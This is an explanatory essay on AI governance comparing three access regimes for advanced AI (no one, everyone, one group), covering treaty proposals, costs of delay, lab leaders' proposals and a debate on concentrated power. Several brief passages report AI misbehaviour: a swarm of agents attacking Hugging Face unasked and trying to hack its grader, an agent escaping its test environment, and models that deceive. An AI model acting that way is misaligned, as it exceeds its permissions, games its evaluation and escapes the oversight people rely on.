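# Who should have advanced AI: no one, everyone or one group

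## What the three regimes are and what "access" means

The question of who should have advanced artificial intelligence (AI) belongs to AI governance, the study of how companies, governments and international bodies direct the technology. Advanced AI here means AI that can do most of what skilled people do, or more, so that having it brings real economic, political or military power. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. The question has three simple answers: no one, everyone or one group. Each describes an access regime, a rule or state of affairs that determines who can use, hold or direct advanced AI. A parliament can create an access regime deliberately, but one can also arise unplanned from a market, for example because only two firms can afford the machines.

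People had a similar argument about computers. The AI safety researcher Boaz Barak recalls in *All Watched Over* (2026) that computers in the 1960s were large machines from companies such as IBM, and that many on the left hated them as part of the military-industrial complex. Californian hobbyists of the 1970s wanted small, cheap machines as tools of liberation, and their movement led to the Apple II and the personal computer. AI has so far gone the other way, because more computing power makes models more capable. The leading systems keep growing and run in ever larger data centres. Barak accepts that trend but denies that it determines who will be in charge.

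Under no access, nobody builds or uses advanced AI, either temporarily or permanently. For example, the United States, China and every other state with a large supply of chips could sign a treaty that forbids training any model above a fixed size, with inspectors visiting data centres to check. Existing chatbots would keep working, but no laboratory, army or ministry would have anything much stronger. A company that trained such a model would break the treaty even if it never used or released it.

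Universal access means that anyone can use advanced AI. In the strong form, people hold the model themselves. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes East African farmers who use a phone to diagnose disease in cassava plants without a network connection, because the whole model fits on the device. Access to advanced AI would be universal in this strong sense if everyone had a model on their phone that could also do the work of a plant-breeding institute or a weapons laboratory. In the weaker form, everyone can use the model, but only through a service that somebody else runs.

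Under concentrated control, one company, government or small group decides what advanced AI does and for whom. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has described advanced AI as "a country of geniuses in a data center", and Barak asks who rules that country. For example, a single firm might run ten million copies of its best model, with their tasks set by a president who has pressured the firm. Everyone else's access could be generous, but it would depend on the president's permission.

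### Four meanings of "access"

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from the word "access", which people use for at least four things: using a hosted service, holding a model's weights, having the computing power to run or train a model, and having a say over what the AI may do. There are gradations even between the first two; *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) counts six levels from fully closed to fully open. The four kinds of access can differ greatly for a single model, as they do for the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro.

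Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* introduced the model in October 2026 as a service, available on the company's website and through an API for other people's software. This is hosted access, in which people use the model through its owner's servers and the owner can monitor, limit or end that use. Hosted access is easy to start using, but users have no copy of the model to keep using if the owner ends the service.

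The weights are the numbers that training produces, and a copy of them is a copy of the model. A model that anyone can download, run and alter has open weights, and its maker cannot recall it. In November, Moonshot AI put the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, so that others could run the model independently (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). Lambert, in *Open Language Models* (2026), keeps the term "open source" for releases that also include the training data and code. Open weights also come with a licence. Moonshot made K3.1 Pro from Kimi K3, whose licence requires a firm that sells the model as a service to get a separate agreement once its revenue passes $20 million. Lambert notes that courts have yet to test many of these terms. A licence is also a weak check on somebody planning a crime. Sometimes people get the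 weights without permission. In 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model only to researchers and others whom it approved case by case, but a week later a leaked copy was on a public file-sharing network (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, *Democratising AI*, 2023).

A model's weights are of little use without the hardware to run them. The chipmaker AMD (2026) published instructions for running Kimi K3, whose files take up about 1.56 terabytes, on eight data-centre processors. Each has 288 gibibytes of memory, of which the weights fill about 191. No home computer has nearly that much memory. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Release*, priced eight processors for DeepSeek v3, an earlier Chinese model, at $256,000 or more, excluding servers.

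Altering a large model takes more memory than running it. By Solaiman and colleagues' figures, retraining all the weights of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B needed 3.25 terabytes, about four times what it took to run the model at its original precision. People without such machines can rent them, but they still depend on another company's servers. Some small, compressed models run on a personal computer, usually with some loss of ability. Almost no one can train a leading model from scratch. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, complains that a few closed labs have the largest computing clusters, and that the universities whose research made modern AI possible have little access to the strongest systems.

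The last sense of access is a say in what the model refuses, whom it serves, and whether anyone builds the next one. Seger and colleagues found that companies used the phrase "democratising AI" for four separate aims: spreading its use, its development, its profits and its governance. Achieving the first three doesn't give anyone a vote. A public with a vote might also choose to restrict use. Seger and colleagues give the example of an AI tool for discovering drugs. Few people outside pharmaceutical research would gain much from running it, and a malicious user could use it to find poisons. The public might therefore license a few researchers to run the tool and require that the medicines go to anyone who needs them.

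ChatGPT is the reverse case. OpenAI, its maker, had passed a billion active users by the end of July 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). In OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), from late September, the company put the figure at 1.2 billion a week. All of those people can use the AI for whatever they like within limits set by OpenAI, which also picks the model that answers, fixes the price and can close the account. Universal use and concentrated control can therefore exist in the same product. The American civil-liberties group ACLU regards something close to this as the worst case, in which one entity, or a handful, controls the language models that everyone uses.

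*Distinguishing ways AI can be "concentrated"* argues that this view is too gloomy. The essay separates concentration in developing AI, in providing it and in controlling it. It argues that a few firms build the best models, but users decide what the models do day to day, so control is fairly widely spread. A reader objected that whoever owns the hardware and software can cut everyone off. The reply was that Amazon also owns its servers but makes money by renting them out, and that a bank hosts its customers' accounts but isn't free to empty them.

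Both comparisons are fair, but they depend on the owner needing customers and fearing courts. A firm would need customers much less if its AI could earn money, invent things and fight on its behalf. The reply also conceded that if a company could easily seize the AIs it hosts, a few people had held control all along. A better test is who gets their way when the user and the owner want different things. By that test, a ChatGPT user has use of the AI but very little control over it, while someone with a copy of Kimi's weights and enough processors to run them has both.

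In December 2026 the world has a mixture of regimes. More than a billion people use hosted services. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) estimates that on 3 December the best downloadable model, K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed model. The labs also have stronger unreleased models, and Raschka acknowledges that the labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private. The public has no access to those models in any of the four senses. Nothing resembling the no-access treaty is in force, and the debate is mostly about future systems.

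### Misuse from below and from above

Misuse from below is harm that members of the public do with AI. Solaiman and colleagues list cases that have already occurred: attackers who consulted chatbots before terrorist attacks, malicious code generated by early versions of ChatGPT and Google's Bard, and apps that minors used to make sexual images of other minors. Misuse from above is harm done by those who control the AI, such as a government that uses it to read every citizen's messages or an owner who slants its answers before an election.

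Giving everyone access carries a different kind of risk from giving one group control. Suppose, as an illustration, that one person in a million would use advanced AI for mass murder. A service with 1.2 billion users would then have about 1,200 such people among them. The danger depends much less on how decent the average user is than on how much harm each of the 1,200 could do and how well everyone else could stop them. With a single group in charge, the risk depends on what that one group is like. It may well be good, but if it is bad, nobody outside it has comparable means to resist.

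Guarding against misuse from below can also make misuse from above easier. A company that checks every conversation for poison recipes has built most of what it would need to check for dissent. Barak's examples are the McCarthy period, when there really were many Soviet spies in America, and the National Security Agency surveillance that Edward Snowden exposed, when there really were terrorists. Barak judges in hindsight that the loss of freedom was not worth it. One can dispute either judgment and still accept that, both times, the response to a real danger gave those above more power over everyone.

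### If the AI obeys no one

Most of the comparison between the regimes assumes that the AI does what its controller wants. Saying that one group or everyone "has" advanced AI treats it as a tool, like a printing press or a missile. Making AI behave like a tool is the alignment problem, and developers may fail to solve it.

Suppose an advanced AI disobeys its owners and pursues its own aims. "Concentrated control" would then be the wrong name for a world with a single powerful system, because the AI would hold the power rather than the group that owns it. The group's character, which matters a great deal if the AI is obedient, would no longer matter much. The outcome would depend mainly on whether anyone builds such a system, how many separate systems there are, and whether they act together. No access looks better in that case, because it is the only one of the three regimes in which the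 disobedient system does not exist.

The effects of the other two regimes are harder to compare. *Distinguishing ways AI can be "concentrated"* argues that AIs are less likely to merge into one agent with one goal if a great many people direct them towards different ends, which is a reason to prefer spread-out control. That seems right if the AIs still follow those directions. But if a billion people use copies of the same model, every copy has the same flaws from training, and if one of those flaws is disobedience, their separate instructions protect nobody. Spreading the ability to build advanced AI also adds a risk, because each new developer is another chance to make a system that nobody controls.

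As a middle option, developers might build an AI that follows certain principles no matter who gives the orders, and that refuses even its owner's requests for help with a nerve agent or a coup. This would reduce misuse by both the public and the AI's owners, but whoever writes the principles would have a say over its behaviour that everyone else lacks. Barak favours training guardrails into models but still holds that a model's personality "is never a substitute for our democratic process".

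### Six ways to rank three regimes

Three regimes can stand in six orders, from best to worst.

| Order, best first | What a person who holds it tends to believe |
|---|---|
| None, universal, one group (in live dispute) | Nobody should build advanced AI; if it comes anyway, a single master is the worst outcome |
| None, one group, universal (in live dispute) | Nobody should build advanced AI; if it comes anyway, the fewer hands the better |
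| Universal, none, one group | Wide access does more good than harm, and going without beats having a master |
| Universal, one group, none | Wide access is best, and going without wastes too much to be anything but last |
| One group, none, universal | The right group could use it well, and nobody else should have it |
| One group, universal, none | The right group could use it well, and even a free-for-all beats going without |

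All six are coherent, and the ones with universal access at the top have supporters. Lambert's list of people who want open models includes investors, scientists, people who distrust any single group with so much power, and people who ask why anyone should control the technology. Their case against concentrated control also applies to the first row of the table, whatever they think of a ban.

The two rankings currently in dispute both put no access first, and differ only over whether access for everyone or access for one group is worse. In *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* (ASI is artificial superintelligence), Seth Herd takes the less popular side and favors one group over everyone. He argues that people tend to become better under good circumstances, and that near-perfect power and knowledge are the best circumstances there are. The essay came out of a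 debate with the writer cousin_it, who expects terrible outcomes if one person or a few control the future. Both would prefer that nobody build such AI for now. They argue about which regime is second best because they doubt that the best one is achievable, and anyone who shares that doubt has to settle the same question.

The answer can also depend on how capable the AI is. Someone can consistently want every current model to be open to download and want superintelligence, if it is ever built, to be in as few hands as possible. They then have to say at what level of capability access should become restricted, and who decides when AI has reached it.

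## The case for no one having advanced AI

Most people who think no one should have advanced AI want a temporary ban, but they disagree about what should end it. A ban can be permanent, or it can last for a fixed time or until developers and the public have met stated conditions.

### Permanent bans, conditional bans and fixed delays

Few people argue outright for a permanent ban. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), compiled for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, includes a remark by the actor Stephen Fry that comes close. Fry called superintelligence "by far a frontier too far" and said that by definition people could neither understand nor control it. If that is true by definition, no research could ever make superintelligence safe, and the ban should never end.

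Fry nevertheless signed a statement that would allow a ban on superintelligence to end. The institute released its Statement on Superintelligence on 22 October 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public buy-in and broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably. The AI Safety Newsletter counted over 50,000 signatories. They include the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, and political opponents such as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice.

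The signatories don't all interpret the statement the same way. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told the institute that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, described "a short, unequivocal call for a global ban". On Russell's reading, superintelligence would be treated like a new drug, which a company may sell after showing that it is safe. The wording seems closer to a call for a ban, since a company can't secure public buy-in through laboratory work. The statement also doesn't specify who decides whether a consensus exists, or how many dissenting scientists would prevent one.

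The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe. Its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would halt development until it can proceed without the risks of extinction, geopolitical instability and misuse. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a similar text on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, opposes superintelligence "under present conditions".

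The treaty in MIRI's *Summary* (2026) measures a training run by its number of floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps a computer performs. It requires monitoring of runs above 10²² operations and bars signatories from any run above 10²⁴. Training GPT-4, a leading model when OpenAI released it in 2023, took more than 10²⁵, over ten times the limit. MIRI sets the limit this low because better methods keep reducing the computing power that a dangerous model needs. For the same reason, the treaty restricts research into more efficient training. People could go on using existing models, and developers could still make narrow systems for purposes such as medical diagnosis and industrial automation.

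This ban is meant to be temporary, but it would be hard to end and could last a very long time. The signatories would hold a review conference every three years, but any fundamental change would need the agreement of a council that at first consists of the United States and China. Either country could keep the ban going after the other had decided that the danger was over. The country that wanted to end the ban could withdraw with twelve months' notice, but the other signatories could use those months to make sure that it didn't keep the capacity to build superintelligence.

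The treaty also covers much more than the statement. Hardin defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. A model that only matched skilled professionals wouldn't meet that definition but could still give its owner a great deal of power. Signing the statement therefore doesn't settle who should have such a model.

A delay of fixed length is the simplest of the three. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training the largest models. A fixed delay has a known end date, so it can't become permanent by accident, but it ends then even if no one has learned anything in the meantime.

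Some people favour a ban mainly because they fear tyranny. If nobody has superintelligence, nobody can use it to rule everyone else, so a ban guards against concentrated power until people know how to use such a system well. This reasoning doesn't depend on doubts about alignment, because a superintelligence that obeyed its owner perfectly would be ideal for a dictator. But somebody has to enforce the ban, and MIRI's draft gives two governments a veto over the whole arrangement. A freeze would also leave the strongest existing models with the companies that already have them.

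### The argument for waiting

The argument for no access has three premises. Universal access and concentrated control both carry a large risk of irreversible disaster. Waiting still allows either option to be chosen later. Waiting also does less harm than the disasters it would help to avoid.

Estimates of the risk vary widely. MIRI considers catastrophe the most likely outcome if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods. In a 2024 interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Vitalik Buterin, the creator of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, put the chance of a terrible outcome such as extinction at 8 or 9 percent, down from about 10 percent a year earlier. These are judgments, and nobody has a way to measure the actual risk.

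*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes how a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, although nobody had asked them to, and tried to hack the system that graded them. The economic damage was minimal. Amodei worries that in 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

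Loss of control is a danger whether everyone has advanced AI or only one group does. The other dangers are specific to one arrangement or the other. In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin (2023) fears that a totalitarian government with AI surveillance could stay in power forever, since its opponents would no longer have anywhere distant to regroup. That is a reason to avoid concentrated control, but universal access might solve the problem just as well as a ban. Someone who thinks alignment is easy therefore has to worry about both tyrants and what a billion users might do to conclude that no one should have advanced AI.

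Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the risk of disaster from AI isn't fixed, but depends on how developers train their models, test them and hold them back when something looks wrong. That is surely correct, but good choices by some developers only help if all the others choose well too. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, quotes Amodei conceding that a single company breaking ranks would be enough to endanger the public.

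One argument for waiting is that it keeps options open. People could still build superintelligence after waiting ten years, but they couldn't go back after losing control of one. This argument fails if only some countries wait. Amodei's first objection to a pause is that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, in which case the democracies would have given up their own choice without preserving anyone else's. Whether a treaty could prevent that and whether a ban that everyone obeyed would be good are separate questions.

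Standing still is also dangerous. Buterin pictures humanity at a fork in the road, where one path leads to a happy castle and the other to a dark one. A bear, representing everything that already kills people, is coming up from behind.

A pause also has to be useful. Amodei thinks one made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach anyone much about dangerous AI. It would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive and carry out cyberattacks, and he calls them "an almost endless gold mine of insight". This supports a ban more than Amodei intends, since researchers could study the existing models for years without anyone training a stronger one. But today's models may turn out to be too weak to teach researchers much about the models of 2030. If researchers can only learn to control a superintelligence by working with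 something close to it, a complete halt would also prevent them from learning how.

### What a delay would cost

Buterin is sympathetic to caution about AI but insists that "the costs of even a decade of delay are incredibly high". His main evidence is a chart of life expectancy over the last century. The two world wars, the Spanish flu and China's Great Leap Forward appear as dips, but the gains from better food, sanitation and medicine outweigh each of them. He also complains that regulators notice the 20 people who die in a failed medical experiment much more than the 200,000 who die because a treatment came late. Deaths from delay are easy to ignore because nobody can name the victims.

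The matter is personal for Amodei, whose father died of a disease a few years before a cure arrived. He believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years.

About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent a third of those deaths, delaying it by ten years would lead to about 200 million more deaths, roughly twice the toll of both world wars combined. But about 8 billion people are alive today, so each percentage point of extinction risk amounts to 80 million expected deaths.

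Let *p* be the chance of extinction if developers go ahead now and *q* the chance if they wait *T* years. Let *N* be the number of people alive and *L* the number of lives that advanced AI would save each year. Counting only the lives of people alive today, waiting is worth it when

(*p* − *q*) × *N* > *L* × *T*

With the figures above, a ten-year delay has to reduce the risk by more than 2.5 percentage points to be worthwhile. Someone who starts from Buterin's 8 percent would have to believe that ten years of work could bring it below 5.5 percent. If nobody learns anything during the delay, *p* equals *q* and the delay kills 200 million people without reducing the risk.

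The answer depends heavily on the starting risk. If it is one in a thousand, removing all of it would save 8 million expected lives, fewer than would be lost in five months of delay. If it is one in two, halving it would justify waiting a century. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Buterin for 80,000 Hours, said that a tiny risk would be a reason to speed up and a risk of one in two would make speeding up crazy, but that it is really unclear what to do if the risk is between 1 and 10 percent.

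The calculation leaves out several things, and they don't all favour the same side. Extinction would also prevent every future life, which makes the case for waiting overwhelming for anyone who counts those lives fully. A permanent tyranny might kill few people and still be a catastrophe. If AI raised the world's yearly growth from 3 to 6 percent, a ten-year delay would leave people about a quarter poorer than they could have been, which would hurt most in poor countries. The faster growth could still come later, but people who died during the delay would not benefit from it.

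Supporters of a ban have two good replies. The first is that past technology is a poor guide to AI. In Buterin's account of progress, one version of a technology causes a problem and the next version fixes it, as happened with the ozone layer. That works only if people survive the first version. Buterin himself makes an exception for AI because islands of civilisation would survive a nuclear war or a pandemic but might not survive a hostile superintelligence.

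The other reply is that a ban wouldn't give up all the benefits. Supporters of the Statement on Superintelligence want AI tools for specific problems in health and energy, and existing models would remain available. Those models are already remarkable. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) mentions an AI-written solution to the Riemann hypothesis, previously one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. If existing and narrow AI could deliver half of the medical gains, a ten-year delay would lead to 100 million deaths instead of 200 million. Nobody knows the true share, and MIRI's restrictions on research would probably reduce it.

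The strongest evidence for a short delay comes from Amodei, who opposes pausing. In September he wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment. On the figures used here, a two-year delay would lead to 40 million deaths, and lowering the risk by half a percentage point would offset them. Anyone who accepts both Buterin's estimate of the risk and Amodei's view of what research could achieve should find the delay clearly worthwhile. A ban of several decades is much harder to defend this way, because the deaths add up every year while researchers probably learn less from each extra year.

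### What people say they want

In November 2023 Buterin polled people about a hypothetical technology too dangerous to let anyone use freely. He asked whether they would rather see one party monopolise it or see it delayed by ten years. He asked on three platforms and proposed three different monopolists. He reported "a uniform overwhelming vote for a delay", which surprised him, but his essay doesn't name the platforms or the monopolists or give percentages.

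These polls are weak evidence of what the public thinks. Followers of Ethereum's creator are self-selected, and many of them like cryptocurrency because it has no central owner, so they were always likely to vote against a monopolist. The same people may also have voted on more than one platform, so the three results can't be treated as independent. November 2023 was also a bad month for trust in small groups, because OpenAI's board had just tried to fire Sam Altman and refused to explain its reasons in any detail.

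On the other hand, the audience preferred a ten-year delay to every monopolist in the question, even though technology enthusiasts might have been expected to dislike a delay. The result supports ranking no access above concentrated control, but it doesn't show where universal access ranks, because the question excluded that option.

The Future of Life Institute released a representative national US poll together with its statement. In the poll, 64 percent held that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, 73 percent supported robust regulation, and 5 percent supported the current unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, concluded that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". This overstates the result, because people who don't endorse the status quo may be undecided. The 64 percent figure is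 the closest to a measure of support for a conditional ban, although it comes from an organisation that campaigns for one.

Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reports on a Quinnipiac poll that had no such sponsor. In it, 91 percent of Americans wanted the country to set safety guardrails for AI, 74 percent didn't trust the leaders of AI companies, and more than half expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. Guardrails are compatible with any of the three regimes, so support for them is only weak evidence for this case. The distrust is more telling because it counts against letting a company be the one group in control. Senator Bernie Sanders has gone further than most of his colleagues and called for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence. Neither pollster asked Americans whether they would accept waiting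 longer for cures in return for lower risk.

### What the lab leaders proposed in late 2026

On 30 November 2026 the heads of two leading AI companies published proposals to restrain their own industry. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future. Constantin (2026) describes their two principles in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. The first is that there should be limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, which can loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. The second is that a lab should have to show it has enough safeguards before it passes each threshold.

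Altman and Brockman suggest measuring capability by perplexity, a score that falls as a model gets better at predicting text. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. They don't say where it should be, who would check, or what would happen to a lab that ignored it. In a short commentary with the same title as their post, *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

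OpenAI's post *People must remain in control of the future* calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". The Statement on Superintelligence would stop development until its conditions are met, whereas OpenAI's plan would let it continue until a lab reaches a limit that nobody has yet set. Still, the company's position has moved. *Governance of superintelligence*, an earlier post by Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, argued that stopping superintelligence would be risky and would need something like global surveillance. OpenAI now says that in September it paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from its test environment, and that the pause hurt its competitive position.

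Amodei's essay of the same day is more detailed and opposes a ban more openly. He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" because he believes that authoritarian states must not develop it first, that its benefits are great, and that developers can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that developers could not build AI safely.

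In place of a pause, Amodei wants laws with five elements:

- companies assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or begin using one internally
- government agencies or licensed outsiders test the models, and the government can block a release or a training run
- independent evaluators work inside the companies with roughly the access of an employee
- a speed limit prevents AI from improving itself without human involvement
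- the law moderates how fast capabilities advance across the industry

One way to limit the speed of AI development would be to require a waiting period before a much stronger model may help build the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day waiting period for itself. It has also delayed training its next model from November to January to improve its security and its alignment work. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic.

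These measures could reduce the danger, in principle even by blocking a training run. But they would at most slow the current system, without replacing it. A few companies would still build and own the strongest models, with evaluators on site and a government able to intervene. That may be enough for people who want a delay to make AI safer, if development does slow down, but it does much less for people who want a ban because they think no small group should have superintelligence.

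## The case for control by one group

Some people who would like to ban superintelligence expect a ban to fail, and think that a small group should then have the technology to itself. Few of them are happy with that conclusion, but they reason that a single owner may turn out to be decent, while millions of owners would certainly include some who are not.

### The argument from proliferation

In *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, Seth Herd worries mainly about proliferation, the spread of a capability to more and more actors, when the capability is AI that can invent new weapons and build better AI. A rifle gives its owner a fixed amount of power, but the owner of an advanced AI could use it to build a stronger one. Herd compares it to a gun that can turn into a nuclear weapon. A government that wanted everyone to have moderately powerful AI would struggle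 to stop it from becoming more powerful.

Nuclear deterrence has so far held among a handful of states that have known locations and a lot to lose. Herd thinks wide access to advanced AI would be more like a one-off prisoner's dilemma with many players, an argument he sketched earlier in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* Everyone would be better off if everyone held back, but each holder has a reason to strike before somebody else does. People who play a prisoner's dilemma repeatedly can punish a cheat in the next round, but there is no next round if the first to strike wins absolute power.

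People could try to defend against the weapons instead. In *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?*, a writer called Felix, who works on limiting the spread of AI's offensive abilities, argues that defences would have to work against every kind of weapon. An attacker could release two pandemics at once, or build mirror life, microbes that are made of mirror-image molecules and might resist antibiotics. A country could spend hundreds of billions of dollars on missile interceptors, and an enemy could still send a bomb in a shipping container. Herd's opponent in their debate, cousin_it, expects defenders' AI to keep pace with most threats but accepts there could be exceptions.

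If one successful attack is enough for disaster, defenders have to be extraordinarily reliable. With *n* attacks, each of which gets through with probability *s*, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − *s*)ⁿ

Suppose each of the 1,200 would-be mass murderers among 1.2 billion users in the earlier illustration attacks once with such a weapon. If defenders have a 99.9 percent chance of stopping each attack, there is still a 70 percent chance that at least one gets through. If they have a 99.99 percent chance of stopping each attack, the chance that at least one gets through is 11 percent.

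This argument assumes that the attacks succeed or fail independently, and that any success is a catastrophe for the whole world. Most attacks would do less damage than that. A bomb that destroys one city leaves others able to respond, so the argument is much weaker for weapons of that size. Herd applies it only to AI that could threaten humanity's existence, not to models that help with cyberattacks or even with ordinary engineered diseases.

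### Why containment takes power

If defence can't succeed everywhere, somebody has to stop people from making the weapons. Herd expects this to become harder as factories and computers become more efficient, because a dangerous project could then fit in a small site underground, underwater or in orbit. Inspectors would have to watch every workshop and processor. Whoever ran that system would know what everyone was doing and be able to stop it, so a society that gave everyone advanced AI to avoid a single ruler might end up with one anyway.

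Felix adds that an authority will have to watch a few huge data centres if it acts early but a great many small ones if it acts late, because training keeps getting cheaper. Felix expects the United States and China to nationalise their leading labs and keep everyone else out, much as the superpowers tried to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. Ordinary people could still use AI under this arrangement. A superhuman AI medical researcher could develop drugs for anyone who asked, as long as the authorities had first made sure that it would refuse to design a bioweapon.

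Governments could police the ingredients of weapons instead of the AI, as they already do with enriched uranium. That is far less intrusive when a weapon needs something rare, but if any small biology lab could make the weapon, inspectors would have to watch all of them. Supporters of early control also point out that nobody can recall a model once its weights are public, whereas a government can always release one later. However, a group that has got used to a monopoly may not want to release the model, so the monopoly could be just as hard to reverse as a public release.

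The argument shows that somebody needs the power to stop others if cheap weapons of this kind are possible. A ban on advanced AI would need an enforcer for the same reason. But the argument doesn't show that the enforcer should also decide what AI does for everyone else. A nuclear inspectorate can help shut down an illegal enrichment plant without running the world's power stations. Herd mentions a possible system in which many parties share control of the monitoring, with encryption and publicly checked AIs that answer security questions and keep everything else private. He finds existing proposals for this badly underdeveloped, and thinks that an enforcer strong enough to stop every rival could probably use the same power against anyone it liked. If so, only its own self-restraint would limit it, and a great deal would depend on who is in charge.

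### Herd's case for a secure ruler

Herd thinks that competition for power corrupts people, and that secure power "probably purifies" them. Most people assume that whoever is in charge would become a monster, because they believe power itself corrupts.

He starts from the view that the vast majority of people are basically good, meaning that they wish others well more than they wish them ill. He includes most of those whom psychologists would call psychopaths. He considers powerful people modestly worse than average, but thinks they still usually care for their children and pets, attempt some charity, and rarely torment anyone for fun.

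Herd blames most of history's cruelty on rulers' circumstances. A king who lost his throne could expect to die, perhaps under torture and with his family. Rulers also wanted their subjects' labour and their neighbours' land, and they were badly informed. Herd cites a Soviet regional party chief who assured Khrushchev that he could triple meat production. The region slaughtered so many animals that it crippled production in later years. Herd estimates that famines from mismanagement killed at least ten times as many people under dictatorships as malice did, although he notes that the ratio depends on how one classifies deaths that rulers didn't want but accepted.

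Herd also discusses the last period of Russian serfdom, when nobles exploited their serfs mainly for money and some of the worst abuses came from nobles facing ruin. This is thin evidence, since he says everything he knows about the period comes from asking two AI models.

The sole owner of an obedient superintelligence would have no rivals to fear, would not need anyone's labour, and could get true answers just by asking. Generosity would also take little of the ruler's wealth. If AI made the economy a thousand times larger, a ruler who spent 1 percent of it on everyone else would give them ten times what all of humanity produces today. Herd imagines that people might have to celebrate "Samday" every week for a decade or a millennium, but he thinks most rulers would rather be remembered as heroes than as villains if both were equally easy. He expects that, after centuries of reflection,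 a typical ruler would leave people free and care about their welfare, while keeping a lot of resources for pet projects.

Felix similarly argues that if a handful of people controlled nearly all labour, only a few of them would need to care slightly about everyone else for everyone to live well, because providing for everyone would take such a small share of their resources. A commenter replied that people also enjoy dominating others, often more than they enjoy helping them. That seems right, and it weakens Herd's version too, because cruelty would also take only a small share of a ruler's resources. In the same enlarged economy, a ruler could spend one ten-thousandth of output on punishing old enemies, an amount equal to a tenth of today's world output, and still be generous to everyone else. Felix later conceded having given too little weight to rulers who actively want bad outcomes.

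Herd puts the chance of a good or very good outcome at 90 to 99 percent if one powerful person gains control of an obedient superintelligence and can keep that control for as long as they like. "Good" means that both the inhabitants and the most thoughtful people alive today would approve. He puts the risk of a very bad outcome at 1 to 10 percent, mainly because the ruler might be extremely sadistic or have no empathy. These ranges leave almost no room for futures that are merely stunted, which Herd thinks are unlikely to last, if only because the ruler would get bored or curious.

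These figures are his own judgment, and he calls the matter "far too uncertain to bet the future on". He would rather nobody built such AI until people understand it better and have better plans. He also favours wide access to weaker models, including the next generation of open ones, up to the point where AI could threaten humanity's existence. He prefers control by one group only beyond that point, and only because he doubts that people will hold off on building such AI.

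Herd also says that he would be undecided between concentration and proliferation if he weren't worried that one of many developers would build a severely misaligned AI. So his optimism about rulers makes concentrated control look less terrible to him, but it isn't enough on its own to make him prefer it.

### Leopold's two countries

Herd and cousin_it exchanged drafts of their statements for about ten rounds over a month, each revising in response to the other, but they still disagreed at the end.

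cousin_it's main historical example is Leopold II, who was good to the Belgians and horrible to the Congolese at the same time. The ruler's character was the same in both places, so cousin_it concludes that the size of the power gap explains the difference. Herd answers that Leopold's agents brutalised the Congolese for the sake of the rubber trade, and that a ruler with a superintelligence wouldn't need rubber.

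Leopold's example can't show whether unchecked power or the need to extract a product explains his conduct, because he had both in the Congo. In Belgium, he had to deal with a parliament and had no such trade, so both explanations fit what he did there too. They predict different behavior from a ruler with unchecked power and no need of the product, and there has never been such a ruler. Herd is right that history is an imperfect guide here, but for the same reason he has no examples of secure power making anyone better.

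cousin_it has a second case ready for rulers who don't need their subjects. The early United States didn't need the labour of Native Americans, and that didn't protect them. Herd says that settlers wanted their land, which a ruler with galaxies to spare wouldn't. Even then, cousin_it asks, why would the ruler's favourite creatures be us? The ruler could create new ones, or keep the people who please him and discard the rest. Herd relies on ordinary empathy at this point, and pets are among his examples of it. They aren't entirely reassuring, since people who love dogs have also bred them into shapes that suit their owners.

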